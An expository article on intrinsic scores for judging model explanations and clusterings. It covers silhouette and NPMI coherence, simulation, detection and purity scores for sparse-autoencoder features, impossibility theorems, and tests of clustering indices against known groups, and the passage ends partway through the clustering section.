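# When intrinsic quality scores for model explanations track understanding and when they fail

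## What an intrinsic quality score is and how it is computed

An intrinsic quality score is a number that rates a result by its own properties, without comparing it to a correct answer or observing anyone use it. Researchers use such scores when they have no correct answer to compare with. For example, there is no list of the right groups for a program that sorts a shop's customers, or of the right themes for a program that finds themes in a newspaper archive. Interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models, has the same problem. A researcher who obtains the description "this part of the network responds to legal terms" seldom has a verified description to compare it with. So people grade the output by something they can calculate, such as how tightly the groups hold together or how well the description predicts the network's activity, and hope that this number rises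 and falls with the quality they care about.

An intrinsic score for an explanation of an AI model uses only the data, the model and the explanation. An extrinsic test checks against something outside the score: a known answer, a person's performance, or a practical task. These terms are slightly wider versions of standard ones from clustering, the sorting of items into groups by similarity. *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (Hassan, Tayfor and colleagues, 2024) describes internal validation, which uses only the data and the grouping, and external validation, which compares the grouping with labels supplied from outside.

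People also mean different things by a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as "how accurately [an explanation] reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode. The explanation "Refused because of low income" would be plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every number in the model would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it.

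That printout is the reason for a separate term, understanding, which here means being able to use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, foresee the effect of changing the model, or find the model's faults. Experiments can test for understanding in this narrow sense. It leaves out the feeling of insight, which people can have about a wrong explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help, and measures whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors or find new facts. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants may pick the better of two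 explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in an input to change the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal definition as a proxy for quality.

Intrinsic scores belong to the functionally grounded level, but some extrinsic tests do too. For example, a researcher can build a network with a known mechanism and check whether an explanation recovers it, which is an extrinsic test that needs no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded evaluation was most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question, though they allowed for exceptions, such as methods still too immature for human trials.

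### The silhouette score for clusters

Most internal measures of clustering combine two quantities that Hassan and colleagues call compactness (items in the same group lie close together) and separation (different groups lie far apart). The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, does this for each item separately. Let a be the item's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

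s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the item is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative value means it is closer, on average, to another group than to its own. The score of a whole clustering is the average over all items.

For example, the points (0,0), (10,0), (0,1) and (10,1) are the corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high. Grouping them by column puts (0,0) with (0,1) and (10,0) with (10,1). The only other point in the group containing (0,0) is 1 unit away, so a = 1. The two points in the other group are 10 and about 10.05 units away, so b is about 10.02. The silhouette of (0,0) is (10.02 − 1)/10.02, or about 0.90, and by symmetry every other point has the same value. Grouping by row instead puts (0,0) with (10,0). Then a = 10 and b is the average of 1 and 10.05, or about 5.52, so the silhouette is (5.52 −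 10)/10, or about −0.45. These values indicate an excellent grouping by column and a bad one by row.

Dividing the first coordinate of every point by 100 gives (0,0), (0.1,0), (0,1) and (0.1,1), so the rectangle is now tall and thin. Grouping by row now scores about 0.90 and grouping by column about −0.45, so the two groupings have swapped scores exactly. If the first coordinate were a length in centimetres, the division would only convert it to metres, without changing the objects themselves.

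The silhouette measures how well a grouping fits the distance someone chose, not whether that distance is suitable. If the two coordinates were a customer's age and yearly spending, the shop would have to decide how many years of age count as much as a thousand euros of spending, and which groups score best would depend on that decision. The same caution applies to silhouettes computed for parts of a neural network.

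### Coherence for topics

A topic model is a program that reads a collection of documents and returns lists of words, each list supposed to represent a theme. "Nurse, ward, patient, dose" would be a promising list. Topic coherence scores rate such a list by how often its words turn up together in some body of text, and a common version uses normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words x and y,

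NPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / ( −log p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of passages that contain the first word, p(y) the share that contain the second, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. The researcher chooses whether a passage is a whole document or a window of a few words. The fraction inside the logarithm in the numerator is the ratio of how often the words occur together to how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log p(x, y) puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means the words never occur together, 0 means they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they only occur together.

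Suppose "nurse" and "ward" each appear in one passage out of a hundred, and appear together in one out of a thousand. By chance alone, they would appear together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of passages, so they do so ten times as often as chance predicts. The numerator is log 10 and the denominator is log 1000, which gives an NPMI of one third, or about 0.33. For a topic with ten top words, the score is usually the average NPMI over all 45 pairs.

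Coherence depends on the choice of text, just as the silhouette depends on the choice of distance. In a different archive, "nurse" and "ward" might be just as common separately but appear together in only 2 passages out of 10,000, perhaps because the archive covers local elections and most of its wards are electoral ones. The same pair would then score about 0.08. Coherence also doesn't measure whether the topic describes the documents that the model assigned to it, or whether a reader would find it useful. For example, a list of words from the legal notice at the foot of every article would be highly coherent.

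### What there is to explain inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the main list passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers per token.

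The individual units of a network, its neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it becomes active in several unrelated contexts. One proposed cause is superposition. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that language models represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many features. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, a particular mixture of activation values, that researchers treat as a unit to be explained.

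A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that looks for such directions. It takes an activation list x and tries to rebuild it out of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, the two steps are

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one feature direction. The first step measures how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so most features can be switched off at any given token. The second step adds up the active directions, each in proportion to its strength, and gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity small:

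‖x − x̂‖² + α · (sum of the entries of c)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Reconstruction error is itself an intrinsic score, and some researchers have since used it to grade written explanations, but here it is used only to train the dictionary. Training produces thousands or even millions of unnamed directions, each with a record of where it is active in a body of text.

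### Simulation: predicting the activations from the explanation

Naming a million features by hand is not feasible. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used a language model both to write the explanations and to grade them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer model receives stretches of text together with a neuron's activations on them and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A scorer model, which Bills and colleagues called the simulator, receives the description and some other texts and predicts the neuron's activations on those texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. GPT-4 filled both roles, and the neurons came from the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

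Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoder features. They took fragments of 64 tokens from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded a feature's activation on every token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from 5 of the 20 fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations, token by token, on 5 other high-activation fragments and 5 random ones. The feature's automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over those 640 tokens.

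Suppose a feature is active on the word "seal" when it means the sea animal, and inactive when it means a lid or a stamp. The explainer receives a few sentences about seals on beaches and writes "the word 'seal'". This explanation is slightly too broad, but the examples don't show this. The scorer then makes its predictions for four new texts of six words each, with each word counted as one token for simplicity.

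| Text | True activation on "seal" | Prediction from "the word 'seal'" |
|---|---|---|
| a seal slid off the rock | 8 | 10 |
| the boat passed a sleeping seal | 6 | 10 |
| check the seal on the jar | 0 | 10 |
| the soup needs a little salt | no such word | no such word |

Every other word has a true activation of 0 and a prediction of 0. The Pearson correlation over the 24 words is 0.79. It is 1 when predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 when they have no linear relation to them. The corrected explanation "seals, the sea animal" would lead the scorer to predict 0 for the jar and would score 0.99, so the scores rank the two explanations correctly in this example.

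If the jar text is replaced with another text that has no seal in it, the broad explanation also scores 0.99, the same as the accurate one, because the sample no longer contains a case on which they differ. Such cases are rare in ordinary text. Most random sentences contain no seals of any kind, so a scorer that predicts zero for all of them is correct whichever explanation it is given. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes this weakness in terms of recall (the share of truly active texts that an explanation picks out) and precision (the share of texts it picks out that are truly active). It says simulation scoring is biased towards recall, so an explanation that is too broad loses little of its score.

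Choosing the scoring texts purely at random creates a different problem, because some features are rarely active. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on roughly 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 640 tokens would contain 0.064 active ones on average. About fifteen in sixteen such samples would contain none, and a correlation can't be computed when the activations don't vary. The usual compromise, known as top-and-random scoring, mixes texts of very high activation with random ones. The score then describes a mixture of texts that doesn't occur in practice, and it hardly reflects weak and middling activations, where a feature's behaviour is often least clear.

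The score is intrinsic even though it uses the true activations, because they are an answer key only for the predictions. Nobody has a correct description of the feature to compare the explanation with, and two quite different descriptions can predict the same activations on the texts in the sample. For example, "the word 'seal' in a sentence about the sea" and "seals, the sea animal" would score equally well unless the sample included a sentence about a leaking seal on a submarine.

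Simulation comes closer to understanding, in the working sense above, than a silhouette score does. It is a version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation in which a language model replaces the human participant. But the scorer predicts the activity of one internal unit, whereas people in a human-grounded test would normally predict what the whole model does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of its research, gives an example. A neuron that is active on full stops might help capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "full stops" predicts its activations equally well in either case. It describes when the neuron is active, but not the effects of that activity or the mechanism that produces it, so OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

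### Detection and fuzzing: yes-or-no versions

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) replaces the prediction of exact activation values with simpler questions. An SAE feature is zero nearly everywhere, so predicting its activity is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is active at all. The paper therefore treats an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts where the feature is active from texts where it is not. This also uses fewer tokens. For 100 texts, the paper estimates about 17,000 input tokens for detection and about 105,000 for the more token-efficient form of simulation.

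In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and a batch of whole texts, and marks each text as activating the feature or not. Given the explanation "the word 'seal'", the scorer would mark the rock, boat and jar texts as active and the soup text as inactive. Three of the four answers are right, so the accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some researchers instead report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing would also give 0.5 on this measure.

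Detection does not require the scorer to locate the activity within a text, so the explanation "texts about coastal wildlife" could do well even though the feature is active on one particular word. Fuzzing addresses this by marking certain tokens in each text, with some of the marks deliberately wrong. The scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. Suppose the marks fall on "seal" in the first two texts, "check" in the text about the jar, and "soup" in the last. Given the explanation "the word 'seal'", the scorer accepts the first two, rejects the others, and is right every time.

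The same faulty explanation thus has a fuzzing score of 1.0 and a detection score of 0.75. Paulo and colleagues note that an explanation that identifies the right tokens but neglects their context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, and they recommend computing both. Neither score would have exposed the error if the jar had not been in the sample. Paulo and colleagues also note that randomly chosen inactive texts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain setting. They suggest taking counterexamples from features that point in similar directions.

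Scores with the same name can also be computed differently. To compute detection, Paulo and colleagues score a feature on 100 active texts, 10 from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use the 10 most active texts and 10 random ones. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations would score higher under the second procedure, so a detection score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used.

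### Purity: what else the feature responds to

Suppose that the seal feature has another trigger, which the explainer never came across: it is also active on the word "invoice". Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework for judging how well descriptions match features, proposed a measure called purity with such cases in mind. A language model rates natural texts for how clearly they express the concept in the explanation: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The procedure discards the texts with a rating of 1. It then ranks the remaining texts by the feature's true activation and computes the average precision,

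AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

where pⱼ is the precision and rⱼ the recall among all texts down to position j in the ranking. In words: go down the list from the strongest activation, and each time a text with the concept appears, note what share of the texts so far had it.

For the accurate explanation, "seals, the sea animal", the ranking might begin with the rock text (activation 8), followed by "she paid the invoice on Friday" (7) and the boat text (6), with the jar and soup texts at zero. The rock and boat texts are rated 2, and the others are rated 0. After the rock text, recall is ½ and precision is 1. After the boat text, recall is 1, but precision is ⅔ because one of the three texts so far is the invoice. Purity is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 0.83. Without the invoice, it would be 1. A random ranking would score roughly the share of texts that have the concept, so the chance level depends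 on the sample.

A feature can have high purity without standing for one idea. Puri and colleagues say explicitly that a feature may respond to unrelated things as long as its description covers all of them, so a feature described as "seals or invoices" could earn a perfect score. The calculation also discards middle ratings, so if a language model gives every text about sea lions a 1, the feature's behaviour on sea lions does not affect the score.

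*FADE* has two companion measures, clarity and responsiveness, for how well text and activation match. For the clarity score, a language model writes new texts from the explanation, and the score compares the feature's activations on those with its activations on ordinary texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the new text has the higher activation, clarity is |2P − 1|. The absolute value lets a feature that is reliably less active when the concept is present also reach a clarity of 1, because such a feature still carries information about the concept. Responsiveness applies the same formula to the rated natural texts. The explanation "the word 'seal'" would probably get a lower clarity score, since some of the sentences a model writes from it would be about jars.

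### Scores that change the model

All the measures so far compare an explanation with the feature's activations on some text without intervening on the model, so they cannot distinguish the neuron that prepares a capital letter from the neuron that counts sentences. A few scores do intervene, including the ablation score, which Bills and colleagues defined and Atkinson and Feucht describe. To compute it, one replaces the neuron's true activations with those the scorer predicted and measures how far the model's output probabilities move, then does the same with the neuron's average activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first change to the second. If the predictions shift the output by 0.02 and the average shifts it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. Because this takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation as a stand-in.

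Other interventions test whether changing a feature's activation has the effect that its description suggests. Paulo and colleagues generate text from the model with and without an intervention on the feature, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation after reading the altered text. Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by a range of factors and have a language model judge what share of the resulting texts contain the concept. If 5% mention seals with the feature set to zero and 43% do at the most effective setting, the score is (0.43 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.40. Puri and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it measures how far one can steer the output towards the concept, not how the model uses the feature without intervention.

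An intervention score used by itself is intrinsic because it needs no reference answer and no user. It can also serve as an extrinsic test of another score, for example by checking whether features with high simulation scores have the effects that their explanations suggest.

### Erasure: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The explanations above describe a part of a model. An older kind explains a single decision by highlighting the input words that mattered most. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language systems that give such highlighted snippets as reasons, included two scores computed by deleting words. In the formulas given by Hsia and colleagues, f(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text x, f(e) is its confidence in the same prediction when it receives only the highlighted words, and f(x∖e) is its confidence when it receives everything except those words.

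comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Comprehensiveness is high if deleting the highlighted words makes the model much less confident in its prediction, and sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when given only those words. *ERASER* defined sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that lower was better, but Hsia and colleagues reversed it. Their example is a short film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone produced a confidence of 0.65, sufficiency would be −0.05.

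The model's original confidence limits how high both scores can go. In this case comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.7 and sufficiency cannot exceed 0.3. For any model, their sum cannot exceed 1. Comparing the scores of a cautious model and a confident one therefore partly compares their confidence.

Deletion can also mislead when a text contains redundant evidence. If "like" and "great" would each be enough for a positive verdict, highlighting only "great" gives a comprehensiveness near zero, however heavily the model relied on it. Hsia and colleagues raise the more general concern that a review with its key words removed does not resemble the reviews the model normally handles. The subtraction cannot distinguish a fall in confidence caused by the loss of important evidence from one caused by the oddness of the remaining text.

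Neither calculation involves a reader. *ERASER* does include human judgement, since annotators marked the passages in its datasets that support each answer, and one can compare a model's highlights with theirs. That comparison assesses plausibility. A model may have based its answer on a word that no annotator would think of marking, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the annotators' marks.

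## What mathematical results say about scores that use no reference answer

The seal feature and the four-point rectangle are each a single case in which a score fails. Mathematicians have asked more generally whether a better formula could avoid such failures, or whether every score that uses only the data and the result is subject to them. Most of the early answers concern clustering.

### Kleinberg's theorem and a reply to it

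Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treated a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between items and returns one grouping. Kleinberg proposed three requirements for such a function:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- Richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances makes the method return it.
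- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together, and items in different groups move further apart, the method returns the same grouping as before.

No method meets all three conditions, though each sounds harmless. Three items are enough to show why. By richness, some distances between the items make the method keep all three separate, and others make it put them in one group. Suppose distances of 5, 6 and 7 keep them separate, and 1, 2 and 2 put them together. Multiplying 1, 2 and 2 by ten gives 10, 20 and 20, and scale invariance requires the method to still return a single group, since only the units have changed. But each of these distances is larger than the corresponding one among 5, 6 and 7, so consistency requires the method to keep the items separate, and it can't do both. The same conflict arises with other numbers, because one can always multiply by something large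 enough.

Dropping any one requirement removes the contradiction. For example, a method that always returns four groups lacks richness, and one that joins any points less than 3 metres apart lacks scale invariance.

Kleinberg's theorem is about clustering methods, though, and a method must produce a single grouping, whereas a score can grade any number of them. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) argued that this difference matters and that Kleinberg's version of consistency is too strict. Their example starts with six tight groups of points. If the groups move apart unevenly until they form three distant pairs, the six-way grouping is no worse than before, but a three-way grouping now looks better. Kleinberg's requirement doesn't allow a method that chose the six groups to switch to three.

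Ackerman and Ben-David therefore restated the requirements for scores. Multiplying all distances by the same number must leave a grouping's score unchanged. Tightening its groups and separating them must not worsen its score, though another grouping may then score better. And every grouping, apart from the trivial ones (one big group, or every item alone), must score best for some set of distances. They proved these requirements compatible by finding a score that meets them all, the relative margin, which applies to groups built around central members. It divides each point's distance to its own centre by its distance to the second-closest centre and averages the results, so lower is better. Rescaling all distances leaves the ratio unchanged, and tightening and separating the groups cannot increase it.

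They also had to add a fourth requirement, that a score must not depend on the identity of the items. Without it, a score that doubled whenever two particular customers shared a group could have met the other three.

So sensible clustering scores exist, but the problem is that there are a great many of them. Another score that meets the requirements is the weakest link. It takes the longest hop needed to travel between any two members of a group through other members, and divides it by the shortest distance between members of different groups. Lower is again better. Suppose twenty houses stand on two parallel streets, ten on each, with 10 metres between neighbours and 20 metres between the streets. One can group them by street, or cut both streets in the middle to form a left and a right group.

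| Grouping | Weakest link | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|
| By street | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| By half | 2 | 0.41 |

The weakest link favours the streets and relative margin favours the halves, and the requirements give no reason to prefer either score. They don't help with the rectangle either, because scale invariance covers multiplying all distances by the same number, not stretching one coordinate. The underlying difficulty, which Ackerman and Ben-David acknowledge, is that nobody has an independent definition of clustering to check a list of axioms against.

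Kleinberg's theorem hardly applies to explanations of AI models, since a written description is not a grouping computed from distances. The reply to it is more relevant, at least as a warning. Someone who finds an explanation score with all the reasonable properties they listed still needs to check how many other scores have those properties and whether the scores agree.

### Why a stable answer need not be a correct one

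Repeatability is another check that needs no reference answer. A researcher draws two samples from the same source, clusters each, and measures how often a random pair of items is together in one result and apart in the other. If this rarely happens, the clustering is stable. People commonly use stability to choose the number of groups, on the theory that a method will split real groups at random if the number is too high and merge them at random if it is too low.

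Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that this theory fails for large samples. They considered methods that minimise some quantity, such as k-means, which places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. As the samples grow, the method's result approaches the grouping that minimises that quantity for the whole population. If there is only one such grouping, the results from any two large samples are both close to it, and so close to each other. The method is then stable whether or not the grouping corresponds to anything real.

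The simplest example is a population spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has no groups, but for every k, k-means has exactly one best solution, which cuts the interval into k equal slices, so k-means is stable for every k.

In another example, half the population lies evenly between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. Two groups would be the natural choice. With three groups, k-means has to split one of the intervals, and splitting either gives the same error, so different samples lead to different answers. Practitioners hope to see this instability. But if slightly more than half the population lies in the right-hand interval, splitting that interval becomes the only best solution, and three groups are stable. The instability came from exact symmetry, which few real datasets have.

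The theorem describes the limit of very large samples, and stability measured on small ones can behave differently. This difference does little to support stability as a quality score, because Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can bound the gap between the stability measured on a finite sample and the true value.

Part of this applies directly to explanations. A method that always returns the same grouping is perfectly stable, and so is an explainer that describes every feature as "common English words". For this reason, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has to add a condition to its proposed reliability measure to exclude constant explanations. It also proves that where a model's output jumps, an explanation that tracks the model locally cannot be stable under small changes to the input, so an unstable explanation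 may be the more accurate one there.

### The argument from use

If neither axioms nor stability can settle whether the streets or the halves are the better grouping, the purpose of the grouping can. A street sweeper who cleans one street at a time wants the houses grouped by street. A company placing two parcel lockers, each within a short walk of its customers, wants the halves. In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argued that the right grouping normally depends on its purpose. In their view, the main obstacle to comparing clustering methods scientifically is that people try to do it without asking why someone wants the groups and how they will use them, so researchers should always study clustering in the context of its end use.

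This argument is not a theorem, and one can object that some data fall into groups that serve almost any purpose. When the groups are compact and far apart, the weakest link and relative margin will usually agree on them. But a researcher who doesn't know the groups in advance can't tell from a high score whether the data are of this kind, as the evenly spread population shows for stability.

### Attributions that satisfy their axioms and still mislead

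The best-developed theorem about explanations concerns feature attribution, which gives each input to a model a number for its contribution to one decision. ("Feature" here means an input, such as income or a pixel, not a direction in a network's activations.) Popular attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the case at hand with a baseline, which may be a single reference case or a whole dataset. Their advocates often recommend them because they provably satisfy certain axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined two of these:

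- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

A feature can have the same attribution in two models that respond to small changes in it in opposite ways. Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns 40,000 euros an approval probability of 0.6, and a reference applicant who earns 20,000 a probability of 0.4. Any complete and linear method must give income an attribution of 0.2. In one version of the model, the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65 as income goes from 38,000 to 42,000. In another, it falls from 0.65 to 0.55 over the same range. The attribution is 0.2 in both versions, but a small rise in income helps the applicant in the first and hurts in the second.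 If the reference applicant's probability were also 0.6, the attribution would be zero, although both versions would still respond to income.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any attribution value and any local behaviour, given two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, though still in the range the input can take. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, by any rule that looks only at the attribution. Then

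specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the rates of correct answers that the rule can guarantee for models of each kind. A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1. So the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing about which way an applicant should change an input, or whether a diagnostic model is relying on a watermark in an X-ray.

This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested attributions on both tasks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

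A score for completeness, meaning how closely the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline, would be intrinsic. Explanations that leave the user guessing would still get the maximum score. The theorem does not cover simulation or detection scores for written descriptions, which have no equivalent of completeness.

Other researchers have since found conflicts under different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing importance to single inputs fails even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, but that attributing it to groups can work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across equivalent models.

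### Several perfect explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of a network's internal workings are less ambiguous than attributions, which look at inputs and outputs. It used networks small enough to search very thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute this in more than one way. For example, a network could check that at least one input is on and that not both are, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

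They searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use. In one, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from a candidate algorithm and looked for its intermediate steps inside the network. They tested each match using interchange intervention accuracy. This test replaces an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for a different input, makes the matching replacement in the network, and measures how often the outputs agree. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible,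 because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

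When several explanations predict a network's behaviour equally well, whether it matters which one we use depends on what we want to predict. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only the left pathway has zero error, and so does a circuit containing only the right one. Someone who trusts the left-hand circuit will expect the network to fail when they cut the left pathway, but it will still produce the answer through the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Cutting each pathway in turn, and then both, would reveal the redundancy, which the circuit score does not show.

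It is less certain whether large language models have the same problem, since nobody can list all their circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that did the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found several circuits for one behaviour, but they were not functionally interchangeable. If that holds more widely, further tests could at least distinguish some of the candidate circuits.

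Interchange accuracy measures how well a network matches an algorithm, using a map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be as complicated as one likes, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions. In their experiments, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% on a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents these trivial matches, but the score then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which other researchers dispute for some concepts.

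### Impossible in general, or impossible without a purpose

Some intrinsic scores can work despite these theorems, and Bilodeau and colleagues give an example. Suppose an explanation implies that a model ignores a watermark. One can test this by changing the watermark's pixels many times and recording the output, which requires no reference answer or human user. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to catch over 90% of the models that do respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. This guarantee depends on having a precise question (does this small change move the output by more than 1%?) and on assuming that the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate.

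There are also positive results for internal explanations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for a neuron's concept as supervised learning in reverse, and derives formal guarantees from this analogy for when the result is trustworthy. Some negative results are narrower than they sound. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that a model can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. This rules out a readable explanation that could fully replace a list of every number in the model, but not one that is accurate enough for a particular job.

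The weaker claim, that no score works without a stated purpose or further assumptions, has much better support. No single theorem proves it for every kind of explanation, and simulation, detection and purity scores fall outside all the theorems above. But these scores leave the same kind of gap. A high simulation score for "full stops" does not show what role the neuron plays, and two different texts may be equally useful to a model that rebuilds an activation from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. A researcher who only wants to know when the full-stop neuron is active can then accept the simulation score, while one who wants to know what happens when it is switched off needs a score that includes switching it off.

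## Clustering scores tested against known groups

The theorems show that a clustering score can go wrong, but not how often it does on data people might want to cluster. Researchers have measured this since the 1980s with one basic experiment. They take a dataset whose groups they know, often because they generated it themselves, and have a clustering algorithm divide it into two groups, then three, and so on. They score each result without using the known groups, then check whether the grouping with the best score is the right one.

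### Counting correct guesses

Milligan and Cooper (1985), in *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters*, compared 30 rules for choosing the number of groups. They used artificial datasets, each with two to five non-overlapping groups, and clustered each dataset with four hierarchical methods. These methods build a tree of nested groups, which can be cut at different heights to give different numbers of groups.

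This was an easy task, since cutting the tree at the right number of groups recovered the true groups very well. Several rules worked fairly well, but others still did so poorly that Milligan and Cooper thought they had little validity. They also warned that even the good results might depend on the data. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, two of the best rules were the Duda–Hart index and the Caliński–Harabasz index. The Caliński–Harabasz index, also called the variance ratio criterion (VRC), divides the spread between groups by the spread within them, adjusting for the number of groups.

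A rule that fails on such clear groups is probably no good, but passing is weaker evidence, because a grouping can have the right number of groups and the wrong members. *A new approach for evaluating internal cluster validation indices* (Botta-Dukát, 2023) gives an example with 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, described by 13 chemical measurements. The adjusted Rand index compares a grouping with the known one by checking, for every pair of items, whether both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. One hierarchical method scored −0.011 with three groups and reached its highest value, 0.793, with eight. A few unusual wines probably formed groups of their own, so the method separated the three varieties only when it made more groups.

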